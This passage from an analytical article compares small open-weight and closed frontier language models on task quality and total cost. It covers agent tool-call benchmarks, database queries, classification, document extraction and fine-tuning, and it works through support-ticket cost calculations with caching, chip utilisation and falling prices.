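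| Choose the next step from a result | 53% | 51% | −13 to +18 |
| Combine several sources that may conflict | 40% | 42% | −20 to +16 |
| Carry out a long plan under lasting constraints | 0% | 10% | −18 to −2 |
| All levels | 60.0% | 59.6% | −5 to +6 |

Karmakar and Chatterjee decided in advance to treat the models as equal if the likely difference was under ten points either way. The overall result and the single tool calls met that standard. The three middle levels are inconclusive because 45 matched runs per level are too few to rule out a large difference in either direction. Each level repeated the same five tasks, so even the narrower ranges understate how much the results could vary on other tasks.

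Gemma's lead in following instructions is doubtful. GPT-5 passed four of the five tasks every time and failed all nine runs of the fifth, which asked for a summary of an incident. It had used technical wording that the keyword-based scoring program did not recognise. The authors don't blame the test, because smaller models did well on it, but a human reader might have accepted GPT-5's summaries. Without that task, GPT-5 would lead overall by about three points.

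GPT-5 also dates from August 2025, and OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 when the study appeared in May 2026. So a medium-sized open model had roughly caught up with a nine-month-old frontier model on these tasks. A current frontier model would probably do better, especially on the long plans, where closed models have improved most since GPT-5.

### What a 60% pass rate means for use

An agent that fails four tasks in ten can't work unsupervised. But few companies have work spread evenly over the six levels. For a company whose agent only looks up orders, the relevant result is the one for single tool calls, and Gemma passed 96% of those over its full set of runs.

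If mistakes were independent, a model that gets 96% of single calls right would get 92% of pairs right, but Gemma got 72%. Picking the right value out of one result and passing it to the next tool seems to be a separate difficulty. A company therefore can't predict how a model will do on a chain of steps from its score on each step.

Karmakar and Chatterjee looked for the smallest open model whose pass rate meets a given threshold even at the low end of its margin of error. At a threshold of 80%, a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model was enough for following instructions, and a 3-billion-parameter Ministral was enough for single tool calls. No open model met that threshold on two calls in a row, or even a 60% threshold on the three hardest levels, and GPT-5 would have missed them too.

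Size was a poor predictor of performance. The 14-billion-parameter Ministral passed 24% of the single tool calls, while the 8-billion-parameter version passed 84%. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, passed 93% of single calls but only 16% of two-call tasks, perhaps because of how it formats its calls.

Better instructions sometimes helped. On one planning task, the 8-billion-parameter Ministral went from passing none of five runs to passing all five when told that it must submit its decision. The same sentence had no effect on four other models, including GPT-5. A prompt to plan, then act, then submit lowered the scores of all four models that received it, by 5 to 33 points.

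Gemma's saving over GPT-5 depends on the machine. A run took Gemma 9.6 seconds on a Mac, priced in the paper at $0.50 an hour. Dividing the cost of a run by the pass rate gives $0.0022 per passed task, against $0.0327 for GPT-5, a fifteenfold saving. On a rented cloud chip at $2.50 an hour, the saving was only threefold.

That cloud figure is rough because it multiplies the Mac's running time by a higher rent. A data-centre chip would be faster and could serve many requests at once, so the real saving could be much larger with steady traffic. However, the open model Qwen3 32B, which wrote out long reasoning, cost $0.062 per passed task at the cloud rent, nearly twice as much as GPT-5, and passed fewer tasks.

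A cheap closed model might have saved as much. GPT-5-nano's list prices are a twenty-fifth of GPT-5's, so the same number of tokens would cost about $0.0008 per run, less than running Gemma on the Mac. The study doesn't report how many of the tasks GPT-5-nano could do.

### Questions put to a database

A garage's database may hold the date of each complaint in one column and the customer's own words in another. Ordinary database software can find the complaints from before 2024, but it takes a language model to tell which of them describe an engine problem. Glenn and a colleague at the bank Capital One tested a small open model on 55 questions of this kind in *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models* (2026). The questions fall into five workloads, some of which include photographs or sound recordings.

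The model was Gemma 4 E4B, compressed to fit on a gaming graphics card that rents for $0.18 an hour. It ran inside BlendSQL, a query system that Glenn helped develop. Four rival query systems used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap closed model from Google.

On the workload about cars, five runs cost $0.38 with Gemma and $45 to $93 with the rivals. Only the two most expensive rivals answered all nine questions. Gemma's answers were worse, averaging 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.66 to 0.73 for the rivals. It scored below every rival on four of the nine questions. On one of these, which required picking out recordings of damaged cars, Gemma classified every car as undamaged and returned an empty list. The three rivals that attempted that question got it right.

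Sound was Gemma's main weakness. Across all the workloads, it did slightly better than Gemini on text, 0.03 worse on images and 0.10 worse on sound. The cars result therefore understates the quality a company would get if it only wanted to search written complaints.

Over all five workloads, the small model cost $0.58, while its rivals averaged $227. Each total reflects both a model and a query system, and a good query system saves money with any model by sending it less text. BlendSQL removes duplicates before calling the model and stops once it has the number of results the user requested.

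Because the rivals all used the same closed model, the differences between them come from their query systems. Three questions show how much that can matter (costs are for five runs, with quality in brackets):

| Question about | Gemma with BlendSQL | Cheapest rival | Most expensive rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of film reviews | $0.04 (0.54) | $0.75 (0.57) | $38.60 (0.68) |
| Pairs of product photographs | $0.01 (0.50) | $0.02 (1.00) | $91.15 (0.29) |
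| Written records of cars | $0.05 (0.99) | $6.70 (1.00) | $12.05 (0.99) |

On the photographs, nearly all the difference in cost came from the query system. One rival query system using Gemini produced entirely correct results for a cent more than Gemma cost. On the film reviews, the cost of using Gemini varied about fiftyfold depending on the query system, and Gemma with BlendSQL was about twenty times cheaper than the cheapest Gemini setup. On the car records, the rival systems' costs were similar, which suggests that they all had to process much the same text, and Gemma was more than a hundred times cheaper at the same quality.

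The cars workload as a whole resembles that last row. Stopping early cut BlendSQL's running time there by only about an eighth, so most of the saving probably came from the model and the hardware. It is unclear how much came from the model's size alone, because the experiment used a cheap gaming card and kept it busy with up to 64 requests at a time, while Google's price has to cover its own hardware and profit. Glenn did not run a large open model under similar conditions, which would have separated the effect of size from the other factors.

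The query system, BlendSQL, also improved the answers. On a question that required sorting complaints into 24 categories, it restricted Gemma's output to the category names, which raised quality on that question by 0.35. An engineer who switches to a small model without such controls should expect worse results.

### Sorting political texts

Classification is a simpler job, since the model only has to choose a label. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, 2026) compared five open models that run on a laptop with four models used through APIs. The 34 tasks came from political science and included deciding whether a tweet is uncivil and which of 21 policy topics a report covers. None of the models had extra training.

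The average F1 was 0.668 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.660 for GPT-5.5, and 0.648 for Gemma 4 31B, the best open model run on the laptop. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a far larger open model, did no better than Gemma, scoring 0.647. Qwen3 14B, the only small model by the OpenRouter bands, averaged 0.608 but beat every other model on two of the tasks.

The gap was larger when the labels were more complicated. With the best model of each kind chosen for each task, API models led by 0.005 on simple tasks and by 0.05 on tasks with many labels or several answers per text. Choosing the best models after seeing the results inflates the scores of both kinds, and a real user has to choose beforehand. Hilbig recommends testing a few models on 100 to 300 hand-labelled cases, which is too few to detect a gap of two points.

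All 16,425 answers would have cost about $71 with GPT-5.5 and about $4 with GPT-5.4-nano, a small closed model. Hilbig doesn't put a price on the laptop's time, but at the $0.50 an hour that Karmakar and Chatterjee charged for a Mac, Gemma 4 31B would cost about $8 and the much faster Gemma 4 26B about $2. Gemma 4 26B scored 0.639 and GPT-5.4-nano 0.632, a difference too small to rely on, so choosing the open model over the cheap closed one saves only a couple of dollars. Researchers with confidential texts have a better reason to use the open model, because they can run it on their own laptop.

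### Copying data out of documents

On document extraction, length matters more than almost anything else. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, gave 14 systems 370 business documents, each with a list of fields to fill in. No system had training on this test. The table shows F1 as a percentage for six of them:

| System | Up to 10 pages | Over 50 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B (open, medium) | 93.1 | 26.8 |
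| Lift 9B (open, small, built for extraction) | 87.2 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano (closed, cheap) | 77.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (closed) | 87.9 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5.5 as a coding agent (closed) | 95.7 | 78.9 |
| Opus 4.8 as a coding agent (closed) | 90.1 | 88.1 |

On short documents, Qwen beat Opus 4.8 and came within three points of GPT-5.5. On long documents, its score fell sharply, mostly because it left out whole records, copying the first part of a long list and then stopping.

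The comparison on long documents is not quite fair to Qwen, which had to produce everything in a single call, while the two frontier models could write programs, check their work and try again, at 16 to 28 cents a page. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which also had a single call, did no better than Qwen. A company might get better results from Qwen by splitting long documents into pieces, but Zhang and colleagues did not try this. They also give no costs for the open models. They work for the company behind LlamaExtract, a paid service that came first in their test.

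The short-document column is the relevant one for ordinary invoices of a page or two, and at that length an open model needs no special training to be useful. Lift's score also shows that a model built for extraction in general can score lower than a larger general-purpose model. Like the larger model, it hasn't been trained on the buyer's own invoices.

### Summaries

Small open models have a weaker record on summaries, where they have to decide what matters and add nothing false. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) found that large open models rival closed ones, but small open reasoning models trail the closed GPT-5-mini. Closed models of every kind were more faithful to the conversation than open ones. Lower faithfulness matters more than a slightly lower average score would, because a made-up detail is hard to spot without reading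 the original.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public authorities, compared 39 models on summaries. Microsoft's small open model Phi-4 tied for second place and beat all but one of the large models. Other small models failed to meet basic standards. Large models were consistently good, so a buyer who picks one without testing takes less of a risk.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning can help a model more than a large increase in size. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, a 2025 study, compared a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with LoRA to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was given five worked examples in its prompt. The Llama model scored 3.7 points higher on one set of texts and 3.3 points higher on another. Each test had only a few hundred texts, so chance could account for some of that lead.

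Even a 3-billion-parameter model may be larger than necessary. An encoder, such as Google's BERT, can label text but can't write it. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that fine-tuned encoders did about as well as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. Those two closed models are old by now, but the saving is still large enough that a company with a fixed set of labels and plenty of examples should probably try an encoder before any generative model.

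Fine-tuned models don't always beat frontier models. In *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, Huynh and Pham (2026) asked models to sort Reddit posts by the mental health forum they came from. They expected fine-tuning to beat a frontier model given no examples. An earlier study of the same collection had found that training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised its F1 on anxiety posts from 0.74 to 0.86.

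A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.812 on anxiety posts, and the best frontier model scored 0.846. An encoder with 110 million parameters, already adapted to writing about mental health, scored 0.831. The comparison between the two trained models is uneven because the encoder was trained on about 29,600 posts and Qwen on about 10,000.

Huynh and Pham then deleted the names of the conditions from the posts. About 69% of the anxiety posts contained the word "anxiety" or a variant, so a model could do well just by looking for it. Qwen's score fell by 25 points, the largest drop of any model they tested this way, including a simple classifier that counts words. The frontier model in this part of the test lost fewer than 9 points.

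This is another case of the credit-note problem. In training, Qwen learned a shortcut that worked on posts like its examples but failed on posts by people who had not yet named their condition, the people it is most important for an early-warning tool to find. A company can check for such shortcuts by removing the obvious clues from some of its test cases. An ordinary test set won't reveal them because it contains the same clues as the training examples.

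### A 350-million-parameter model that beat ChatGPT

The most striking result for a fine-tuned model comes from four researchers at Amazon Web Services. Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling*, trained OPT-350M, a Meta model from 2022, on 187,542 examples from ToolBench, a collection of requests that require calls to online services. On 1,100 ToolBench test requests, they report these pass rates:

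| Model | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| OPT-350M, fine-tuned | 77.55% |
| ToolLLaMA, able to back up and try another route | 30.18% |
| ChatGPT | 26.00% |
| ToolLLaMA, one route only | 16.27% |
| Claude | 2.73% |

The comparison with ChatGPT and Claude is unfair because both are old models with no training on ToolBench's unusual format, while all of OPT-350M's training examples used it. Claude's score is so low that it probably reflects trouble with the format more than an inability to use tools. The comparison also includes ChatGPT only without the option to back up and try again, which nearly doubled ToolLLaMA's score.

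ToolLLaMA is a better comparison because its makers also trained it on ToolBench. It has 7 billion parameters, twenty times as many as OPT-350M, but scored 47 points lower. Jhandi and colleagues attribute this gap to the small model using all its capacity for tool calls, but that doesn't explain its lead over a model trained for the same purpose.

The scoring may explain more, because ChatGPT judged whether each written solution looked adequate, and the calls did not have to work on a live service. A model trained on thousands of ToolBench solutions could learn to write similar-looking ones even if the calls would fail. The paper acknowledges the "tight coupling between training data and evaluation metrics" and says that the model may not work well with other tools.

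The study therefore shows that a tiny model can learn the form of a tool call, which is useful when an agent uses a few fixed tools. But the study is weak evidence that such a model can replace a current large one. In *AgentFloor*, the smallest open model, which had 270 million parameters and no training on the tasks, passed no tasks at any level. A better test would train a model of that size on some of those tools and, as *AgentFloor* does, score it on whether its calls produce the right result.

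### A specialist in contracts

*A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compares Olava Extract, a fine-tuned model, with five frontier models. Olava finds 26 items in a contract, such as the parties, the payment term and the notice period for renewal. A frontier model wrote the nearly 90,000 training labels, but lawyers labelled the 24 test contracts. Olava reached an F1 of 0.842, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.820, Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.817 and GPT-5.4 at 0.779. With contracts processed in batches, it cost 78 to 97% less than the frontier models.

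GPT-5.4 found 90% of the right answers and Olava found 87%, but GPT-5.4 also gave more answers that the lawyers had not marked. Which model is better depends on whether missing a clause harms the client more than wrongly flagging one.

The lead over Gemini is small for a test on 24 contracts, and the authors did no statistical tests. They work for Onit, the legal-software company that developed Olava. Some fields also required an exact match with the expected wording, which favours a model trained on that output format over one that was only given instructions. It is safer to conclude that Olava matched the frontier models than that it beat them.

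Olava may not be small in the sense used here either. The paper calls it small because it is a mixture of experts with few active parameters, but it ran on two NVIDIA H200 data-centre chips. The low cost depended on processing many contracts at once on those chips.

Older results on medical text are similar. In *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025), a fine-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters did about as well as GPT-4 at writing hospital discharge summaries, though Google's Gemini did better than both.

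### The results side by side

In the table below, differences in quality are in points out of 100, and a positive difference means the smaller open model did better. A dash marks a row without a cost comparison. The costs exclude training, staff time and idle hardware.

| Task | Models compared | Difference in quality | Difference in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without extra training** | | | |
| Single tool calls | Gemma 4 26B and GPT-5 | +2 | 15 times cheaper on a Mac, 3 times on a cloud chip (all levels) |
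| Long plans | Gemma 4 26B and GPT-5 | −10 | No successes to price |
| Database questions about cars | Gemma 4 E4B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in different query systems | −17 to −24 | About 120 to 240 times cheaper |
| Sorting political texts | Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.5 | −1 | About 9 times cheaper, at $0.50 an hour for the laptop |
| Extraction, short documents | Qwen3.6 35B-A3B and GPT-5.5 as a coding agent | −3 | – |
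| Extraction, long documents | Qwen3.6 35B-A3B and GPT-5.5 as a coding agent | −52 | – |
| Summarising conversations | Small open reasoning models and GPT-5-mini | Behind | – |
| **After fine-tuning** | | | |
| Sorting texts | Llama 3.2 3B and Claude Opus 4.6 | +3 to +4 | – |
| Sorting texts | BERT-type encoders and GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Similar or better | 10 to 100 times cheaper |
| Finding anxiety posts | Qwen2.5-3B and the best frontier model | −3 | – |
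| Tool calls in ToolBench | OPT-350M and ChatGPT | +52, in an unfair test | – |
| Extraction from contracts | Olava Extract and Gemini 3.1 Pro | +2 | 78 to 97% cheaper than five frontier models |
| Hospital discharge summaries | Mistral 7B and GPT-4 | About equal | – |

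## When the saving survives the full bill

A company can include training, staff time, idle hardware and the cost of mistakes in one short calculation. For each call that it moves from a large model to a small one, it saves

$$s = c_L - c_S - \Delta e \times K$$

Here $c_L$ and $c_S$ are the costs per call of the large and small models, $\Delta e$ is the small model's extra error rate, and $K$ is the cost of an error. The company also has to recover $F$, the money it spends on data, training, testing and upkeep. It breaks even after $F/s$ calls, or never if $s$ is zero or negative.

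### A million support tickets a day

Suppose a company sorts a million support tickets a day. Each ticket takes 50 output tokens and 1,500 input tokens, which cover the instructions, the list of categories and the customer's message. At illustrative prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a large model costs $7,500 for input and $1,250 for output, or $8,750 a day. A small model at $0.05 and $0.20 costs $85 a day. If the two are equally accurate, the company saves $8,665 a day by using the small one.

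Now suppose the small model missorts one more ticket in every hundred, and each mistake costs $1, or three minutes of an employee's time at $20 an hour. The 10,000 extra mistakes cost $10,000 a day, so the company would lose money by switching even if the small model were free.

At a thousand tickets a day and the same prices, the small model saves $8.67 a day, or about $3,200 a year. That would pay for very little engineering, even if the small model made no extra mistakes.

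### What an error costs

The $1 per mistake in this example is a guess, but the result depends on it more than on the small model's price. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, call this amount the price of error, the most a company would pay to avoid one mistake. They suggest about $1 for a search in an online shop and more than $100 for a medical note.

They also show how to estimate the price of an error, using medical diagnosis as an example. They assume that one diagnosis in a hundred is wrong and that one in 100,000 leads to a malpractice suit, two thirds of which involve a real error. One wrong diagnosis in 1,500 then ends in a suit. At $500,000 per suit, the average error costs $333. This counts only lawsuits, not harm to patients, so the true figure should be higher. At $333 per error, one extra mistake in about 38,000 calls would wipe out the saving in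 the ticket example.

Zellinger and Thomson conclude that companies should typically use the most powerful model available. They found that on hard mathematics problems, reasoning models were worth their extra cost once a mistake cost more than a cent. A large model alone often beat a cascade once a mistake cost ten cents. But the gap between strong and weak models is far wider on hard mathematics than on ticket sorting. On a routine task, a small model trained on the company's own examples may make fewer mistakes than the large one. In that case, $\Delta e$ is negative and the error term adds to the saving.

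Finding out whether the saving survives requires a large test. At $1 per mistake, the saving in the example disappears if the small model's error rate is 0.87 percentage points higher than the large model's, and a test on 2,000 tickets is too small to detect that difference reliably. Giving both models the same tickets narrows the margin of error if they tend to fail on the same ones.

### Data, training, testing and upkeep

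Suppose the company pays people $10,000 to check 10,000 example tickets, spends $25,000 on engineers who train and test the model, and sets aside $15,000 for a year of retraining and spot checks. Renting an H100 chip for a few hours adds less than $50. At the illustrative prices, the company recovers this $50,000 after 5.8 million tickets if the model makes no extra errors. That takes about six days at a million tickets a day, or almost 16 years at a thousand a day, not counting upkeep after the first year.

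Published payback estimates can look much shorter because they leave out staff costs. *TRACER* (2026) describes a method for trimming what an agent keeps in its context. The method cost $2,800 to train and saves about 39,000 input tokens per session. At 1,000 sessions a day, it pays for itself in 24 days if input costs $3 per million tokens, or 42 days at $1.70. The calculation excludes integration and maintenance. Adding $20,000 of staff time would extend the payback period from 24 days to more than six months.

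### The same tickets at December 2026 prices

The table below shows the cost of processing a million tickets at current list prices. The closed models' prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* and OpenAI's price lists. The open models' prices are what hosts charge through OpenRouter, according to OpenRouter's *Google: Gemma 4 26B A4B* and *Google: Gemma 3 4B*.

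| Model | Input / output (per million tokens) | A million tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra (closed) | $8 / $40 | $14,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | $4 / $20 | $7,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (closed) | $3 / $15 | $5,250 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol (closed) | $2 / $10 | $3,500 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (closed, cheap) | $0.25 / $1.50 | $450 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna (closed, cheap) | $0.10 / $0.50 | $175 |
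| Gemma 4 26B (open, medium) | $0.09 / $0.28 | $149 |
| Gemma 3 4B (open, small) | $0.04 / $0.05 | $63 |

Opus 5.5 is the closest match to the large model in the example. Replacing it with Gemma 4 26B saves $6,851 a day. Replacing it with Haiku 5.5, a cheap closed model, saves $6,825, or 99.6% as much, with no training. The $26 daily difference comes to less than $10,000 a year, which would not cover the assumed upkeep. At a thousand tickets a day, either switch saves about $2,500 a year, and the difference between them is less than $10.

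Gemma 3 4B would save about $113 a day more than Haiku, or $41,000 a year. But it is an older and much smaller model. At $1 per mistake, it would lose that advantage if it missorted one more ticket in every 9,000 than Haiku.

### Caching, batches and reasoning

A company with this much traffic can pay far less than the list price. If every request starts with the same instructions, the provider can store the result of processing them and charge less for reusing it. Anthropic charges 5% of the normal input price for these cached tokens on Opus 5.5 and 10% on Haiku 5.5. Hosts of open models may offer a smaller discount. For example, Doubleword, which runs Gemma 4 26B, charges 25%.

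Work that can wait is cheaper too. Anthropic halves its prices for requests sent in batches, and this discount stacks with caching. OpenAI takes 30% off eligible background requests to GPT-6 Luna and some other models if the customer can wait up to two hours, and 40% off if the customer can wait up to eight. A company could use these discounts for sorting overnight email, but not for live chat.

Reasoning raises the bill because a model may generate hundreds of reasoning tokens, charged as output, before a 50-token answer. Some models don't let the buyer turn reasoning off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, lists only effort settings from "low" to "max".

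The next table applies these changes to a million tickets. It assumes that 1,200 of the 1,500 input tokens are the same for every ticket and that the provider will cache a prompt that short. The last column adds 500 reasoning tokens per ticket at list price.

| Model | List price | With caching | With caching and batches | With reasoning, no discounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $7,000 | $2,440 | $1,220 | $17,000 |
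| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $175 | $67 | $34 | $425 |
| Gemma 4 26B, hosted | $149 | $68 | – | $289 |

Caching cuts the saving from moving Opus's work to Gemma by about two thirds, so the company takes almost three times as long to recover its $50,000. It also removes Gemma's price advantage over Haiku. Replacing a large model that uses reasoning saves much more, but only if the small model can do without reasoning. Gemma with reasoning costs more than Haiku without it.

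### The cost of idle chips

The prices so far are for models that someone else runs. On a company's own hardware, bought or rented, the cost of a call is

$$c_S = \frac{G}{q \times u}$$

where $G$ is the hourly cost of the chip, $q$ the number of calls it can handle in an hour at full load, and $u$ its utilisation, the share of that capacity the company uses. Halving the utilisation doubles the cost of every call.

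Patil (2026) measured this effect in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* by sending requests at different rates to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H100 that cost $6.98 an hour. Each request had 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens.

| Requests per second | Utilisation | Cost per million output tokens | Typical wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | $7.60 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | 39% | $0.79 | 0.05 seconds |
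| 25 | 85% | $0.37 | 0.11 seconds |
| 100 | 100% | $0.31 | 2.6 seconds |

One request a second is 86,400 a day, but it uses only 4% of the chip's capacity. When the chip is close to fully loaded, requests queue and customers wait. Patil found the chip could handle 25 requests a second while meeting a strict limit on delays, at a cost 18% above the minimum. These figures assume somebody else pays for the second chip in a two-chip machine. A company that rents the whole machine but uses only one of its chips pays twice as much.

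Counting input as well as output, Patil's chip handled about 18,700 tokens a second at full load, enough for roughly 12 support tickets. Suppose it can sort ten a second without long delays and rents for $3.99 an hour, the October 2026 list price at the cloud companies Runpod and Lambda, according to IntuitionLabs. A million tickets would cost $111 if the chip were always busy. But one chip can sort only 864,000 a day, so to sort a million a day the company needs two, each 58% busy. They cost $192 a day, more than Haiku 5.5 at list price.

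The comparison depends on the rent. The average H100 on the chip marketplace Akash cost $2.73 an hour in November, which would bring the bill down to $131. But tickets tend to arrive in waves. If the company needs four chips to get through its busiest hour and keeps them all day, it pays $262 even at that rent.

A chip rented at $3.99 an hour costs $96 a day. With a thousand tickets a day, it is in use for less than two minutes and costs almost 14 times as much as Opus 5.5. If the company saved up the day's tickets and rented the chip for one hour, it would pay $4, but Opus would do the same work in a batch for $3.50.

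Other estimates of the break-even point differ widely, mainly because they assume different amounts of work per chip. Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking*, priced an A100, an older chip, at $3.07 an hour. They calculated that it must process 3.7 billion tokens a month to match the price of an API that charges $0.60 per million, or 14.9 billion to match one that charges $0.15. They put the chip's capacity at only 288 million tokens a month, so it could not break even against either API.

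That capacity works out to about 157 tokens a second at full load, which looks far too low. In the paper's own tests of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 200 simultaneous users each received more than 20 tokens a second, or over 4,000 in total if all were receiving text at once. At the assumed 70% utilisation, the chip could then produce about 7 billion tokens a month, which would make it cheaper than the $0.60 API but not the $0.15 one.

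*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) is much more optimistic. It estimates that a $2,000 gaming card running the open model Magistral Small pays for itself in under two weeks if it replaces Claude 4 Opus, and in three months if it replaces GPT-5. As Patil points out, the study assumes the card is fully used during working hours. If it were busy a tenth of that time, it would take about 4 to 30 months to pay for itself.

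A gaming card is still the best case for owning hardware, because it costs little to leave idle. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) considers a small team that uses 30 million tokens a day, which would be about 19,000 support tickets. Electricity costs at most half a cent per million tokens for short requests, but up to 14 cents when each request includes 32,000 tokens of documents. Before electricity costs, a $2,000 card would pay for itself in 15 days if it replaced Opus 5.5, but would take more than a year and a half if it replaced Haiku 5.5.

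### The whole bill

The table below combines token or chip costs with the $50,000 for data, training, testing and upkeep, spread over the first year at $137 a day. It uses list prices without discounts and assumes the host charges no more for a trained version of Gemma than for the original.

| Cost per day | 1,000 tickets | 100,000 tickets | 1 million tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $7 | $700 | $7,000 |
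| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.18 | $18 | $175 |
| Gemma 4 26B, trained and hosted | $137 | $152 | $286 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, trained, on rented H100s | $233 | $233 | $329 |

The trained models cost less than Opus at the two higher volumes but never less than Haiku. The company would also have to test Haiku, which might cost a few thousand dollars. Even after the first year, when only upkeep remains, hosted Gemma would cost about $190 for a million tickets a day.

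A trained model could still be the better choice if it makes fewer mistakes. At a million tickets a day, hosted Gemma costs $111 a day more than Haiku. If each mistake costs $1, Gemma has to make 111 fewer mistakes than Haiku to break even, or about one fewer per 9,000 tickets. Training on the company's own tickets could plausibly achieve that. At 100,000 tickets a day, Gemma has to avoid mistakes on 0.13% of tickets, which is still realistic. At a thousand a day, it has to avoid 137 mistakes, or 14% of all tickets, and Haiku may not make that many.

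A company that wants this accuracy can't always get it by fine-tuning a closed model instead. OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning to new users, and existing customers can use their fine-tuned models only until OpenAI retires the base models. Google Cloud still lists prices for tuned models.

### When prices change before the payback

All these results depend on prices that change every few months. Mozilla estimates that the price of the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or by half every seven or eight months on average.

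A fall like this can strand a conversion, leaving a company with costs that it will never recover. If the monthly saving is $S$ today and shrinks at a steady rate $g$, the total saved after $T$ months is

$$\frac{S}{g}\left(1 - e^{-gT}\right)$$

However long the company waits, this never exceeds $S/g$. At Mozilla's rate, $g$ is about 0.091 a month, so the company can never save more than eleven months' worth of today's saving. A conversion that would pay for itself in six months at today's prices takes nearly nine, and one that would take a year never pays for itself. (This assumes that the company would otherwise have moved to each cheaper model as it appeared. If it would have kept paying for the same expensive one, its saving doesn't shrink.)

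In practice, prices fall in jumps. Anthropic sold Haiku 4.5 at $1 and $5, then released Haiku 5.5 at a tenth of that price. Suppose a company with 100,000 tickets a day had spent $50,000 to move from Haiku 4.5 to Gemma 4 26B. It would have saved $160 a day and expected to break even in about ten months. If Haiku 5.5 came out three months later, the company would have recovered about $14,000, and from then on it would save only $2.60 a day compared with using Haiku 5.5. At that rate, it would take more than 37 years to recover the remaining $36,000.

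The company should then ignore the money it has spent and compare future costs. Upkeep costs $15,000 a year, or $41 a day, so the company should switch to Haiku 5.5 unless its own model makes about 40 fewer mistakes a day. The checked tickets would still be useful for testing Haiku.

Mozilla's figure is for a fixed level of ability, and the prices of the best models don't follow it. According to Yotta Labs (2026), OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September at twice the price of its previous flagship. Later that month, it released GPT-6 Sol and Luna at half the price of the models they replaced. Anthropic cut its top price by a fifth with Fable 5.2 (*Claude Fable 5.2*). On December 1, Google Cloud ended a promotion on Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, which doubled their prices to $4 and $20. The price of Gemini 3.8 Flash will also double when its promotion ends on January 1.

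Among open models, DeepSeek's V4 Pro went up in August from $0.87 per million output tokens to $3.96 at peak hours and $1.98 at other times, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more*. The cheaper V4 Flash also went up, to $0.44 and $1.32 at peak hours, according to APIYI's *DeepSeek is switching to peak/off-peak billing* (2026). At those prices, a million tickets cost $726, more than four times as much as on Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna. Off-peak, they cost $363. The peak hours match the Chinese working day, so an American support desk would mostly pay the lower price.

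Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Warns of 'Significant' Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* reports that demand for computing was outpacing supply. Chip rents show the same pressure. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, along with sharply higher memory prices. IntuitionLabs found that Runpod's list price rose from $3.29 to $3.99 between August and October.

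Expensive memory should raise the cost of running large open models most, because they need so much of it. But it also raises the price of the gaming card that a small company might buy. A company that already owns its chips doesn't pay these increases until it buys more chips, so until then, its saving over renting a model grows if rental prices rise.

### When 10-fold or 100-fold is true

Lambert's claim that small open models can be "100X cheaper" is true for some pairs of models. The table shows how many times cheaper it is to run a million support tickets on each open model at list prices.

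| Model replaced | Gemma 4 26B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | 94 | 224 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 112 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | 23 | 56 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | 1.2 | 2.8 |

A company can cut its token bill 100-fold if it switches from one of the most expensive models, at list price, to a very small one that needs no more tokens. The caching discount on Opus alone cuts Gemma's 112-fold saving to 39-fold if Gemma's host offers no such discount. If the company runs the model itself, the saving also depends on hardware that is cheap and kept busy. The open model in *AgentFloor* was fifteen times cheaper than GPT-5 on a Mac but only three times cheaper on a cloud chip.

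A 100-fold saving on the whole bill is much harder to reach. The company could spend only $70 in total per million tickets. Gemma 3 4B's tokens would take $62.50 of that, leaving $7.50 for training, upkeep and mistakes. To bring the first-year cost of $50,000 down to $7.50 per million tickets, the company would need about 18 million tickets a day, and the model could make no extra errors.

A large company can realistically save 10-fold over Opus. With trained Gemma 4 26B, it needs about 250,000 tickets a day to do so if the model makes no extra errors, or about 780,000 if both models use caching. At a million tickets a day and list prices, the company could tolerate four extra $1 mistakes per 10,000 tickets and still save that much. A smaller company can save more than 10-fold only by avoiding the cost of training. Haiku 5.5 costs a fortieth as much as Opus at any volume, so the smaller company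 should first test whether Haiku sorts its tickets well enough.

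## What businesses and developers use and pay for

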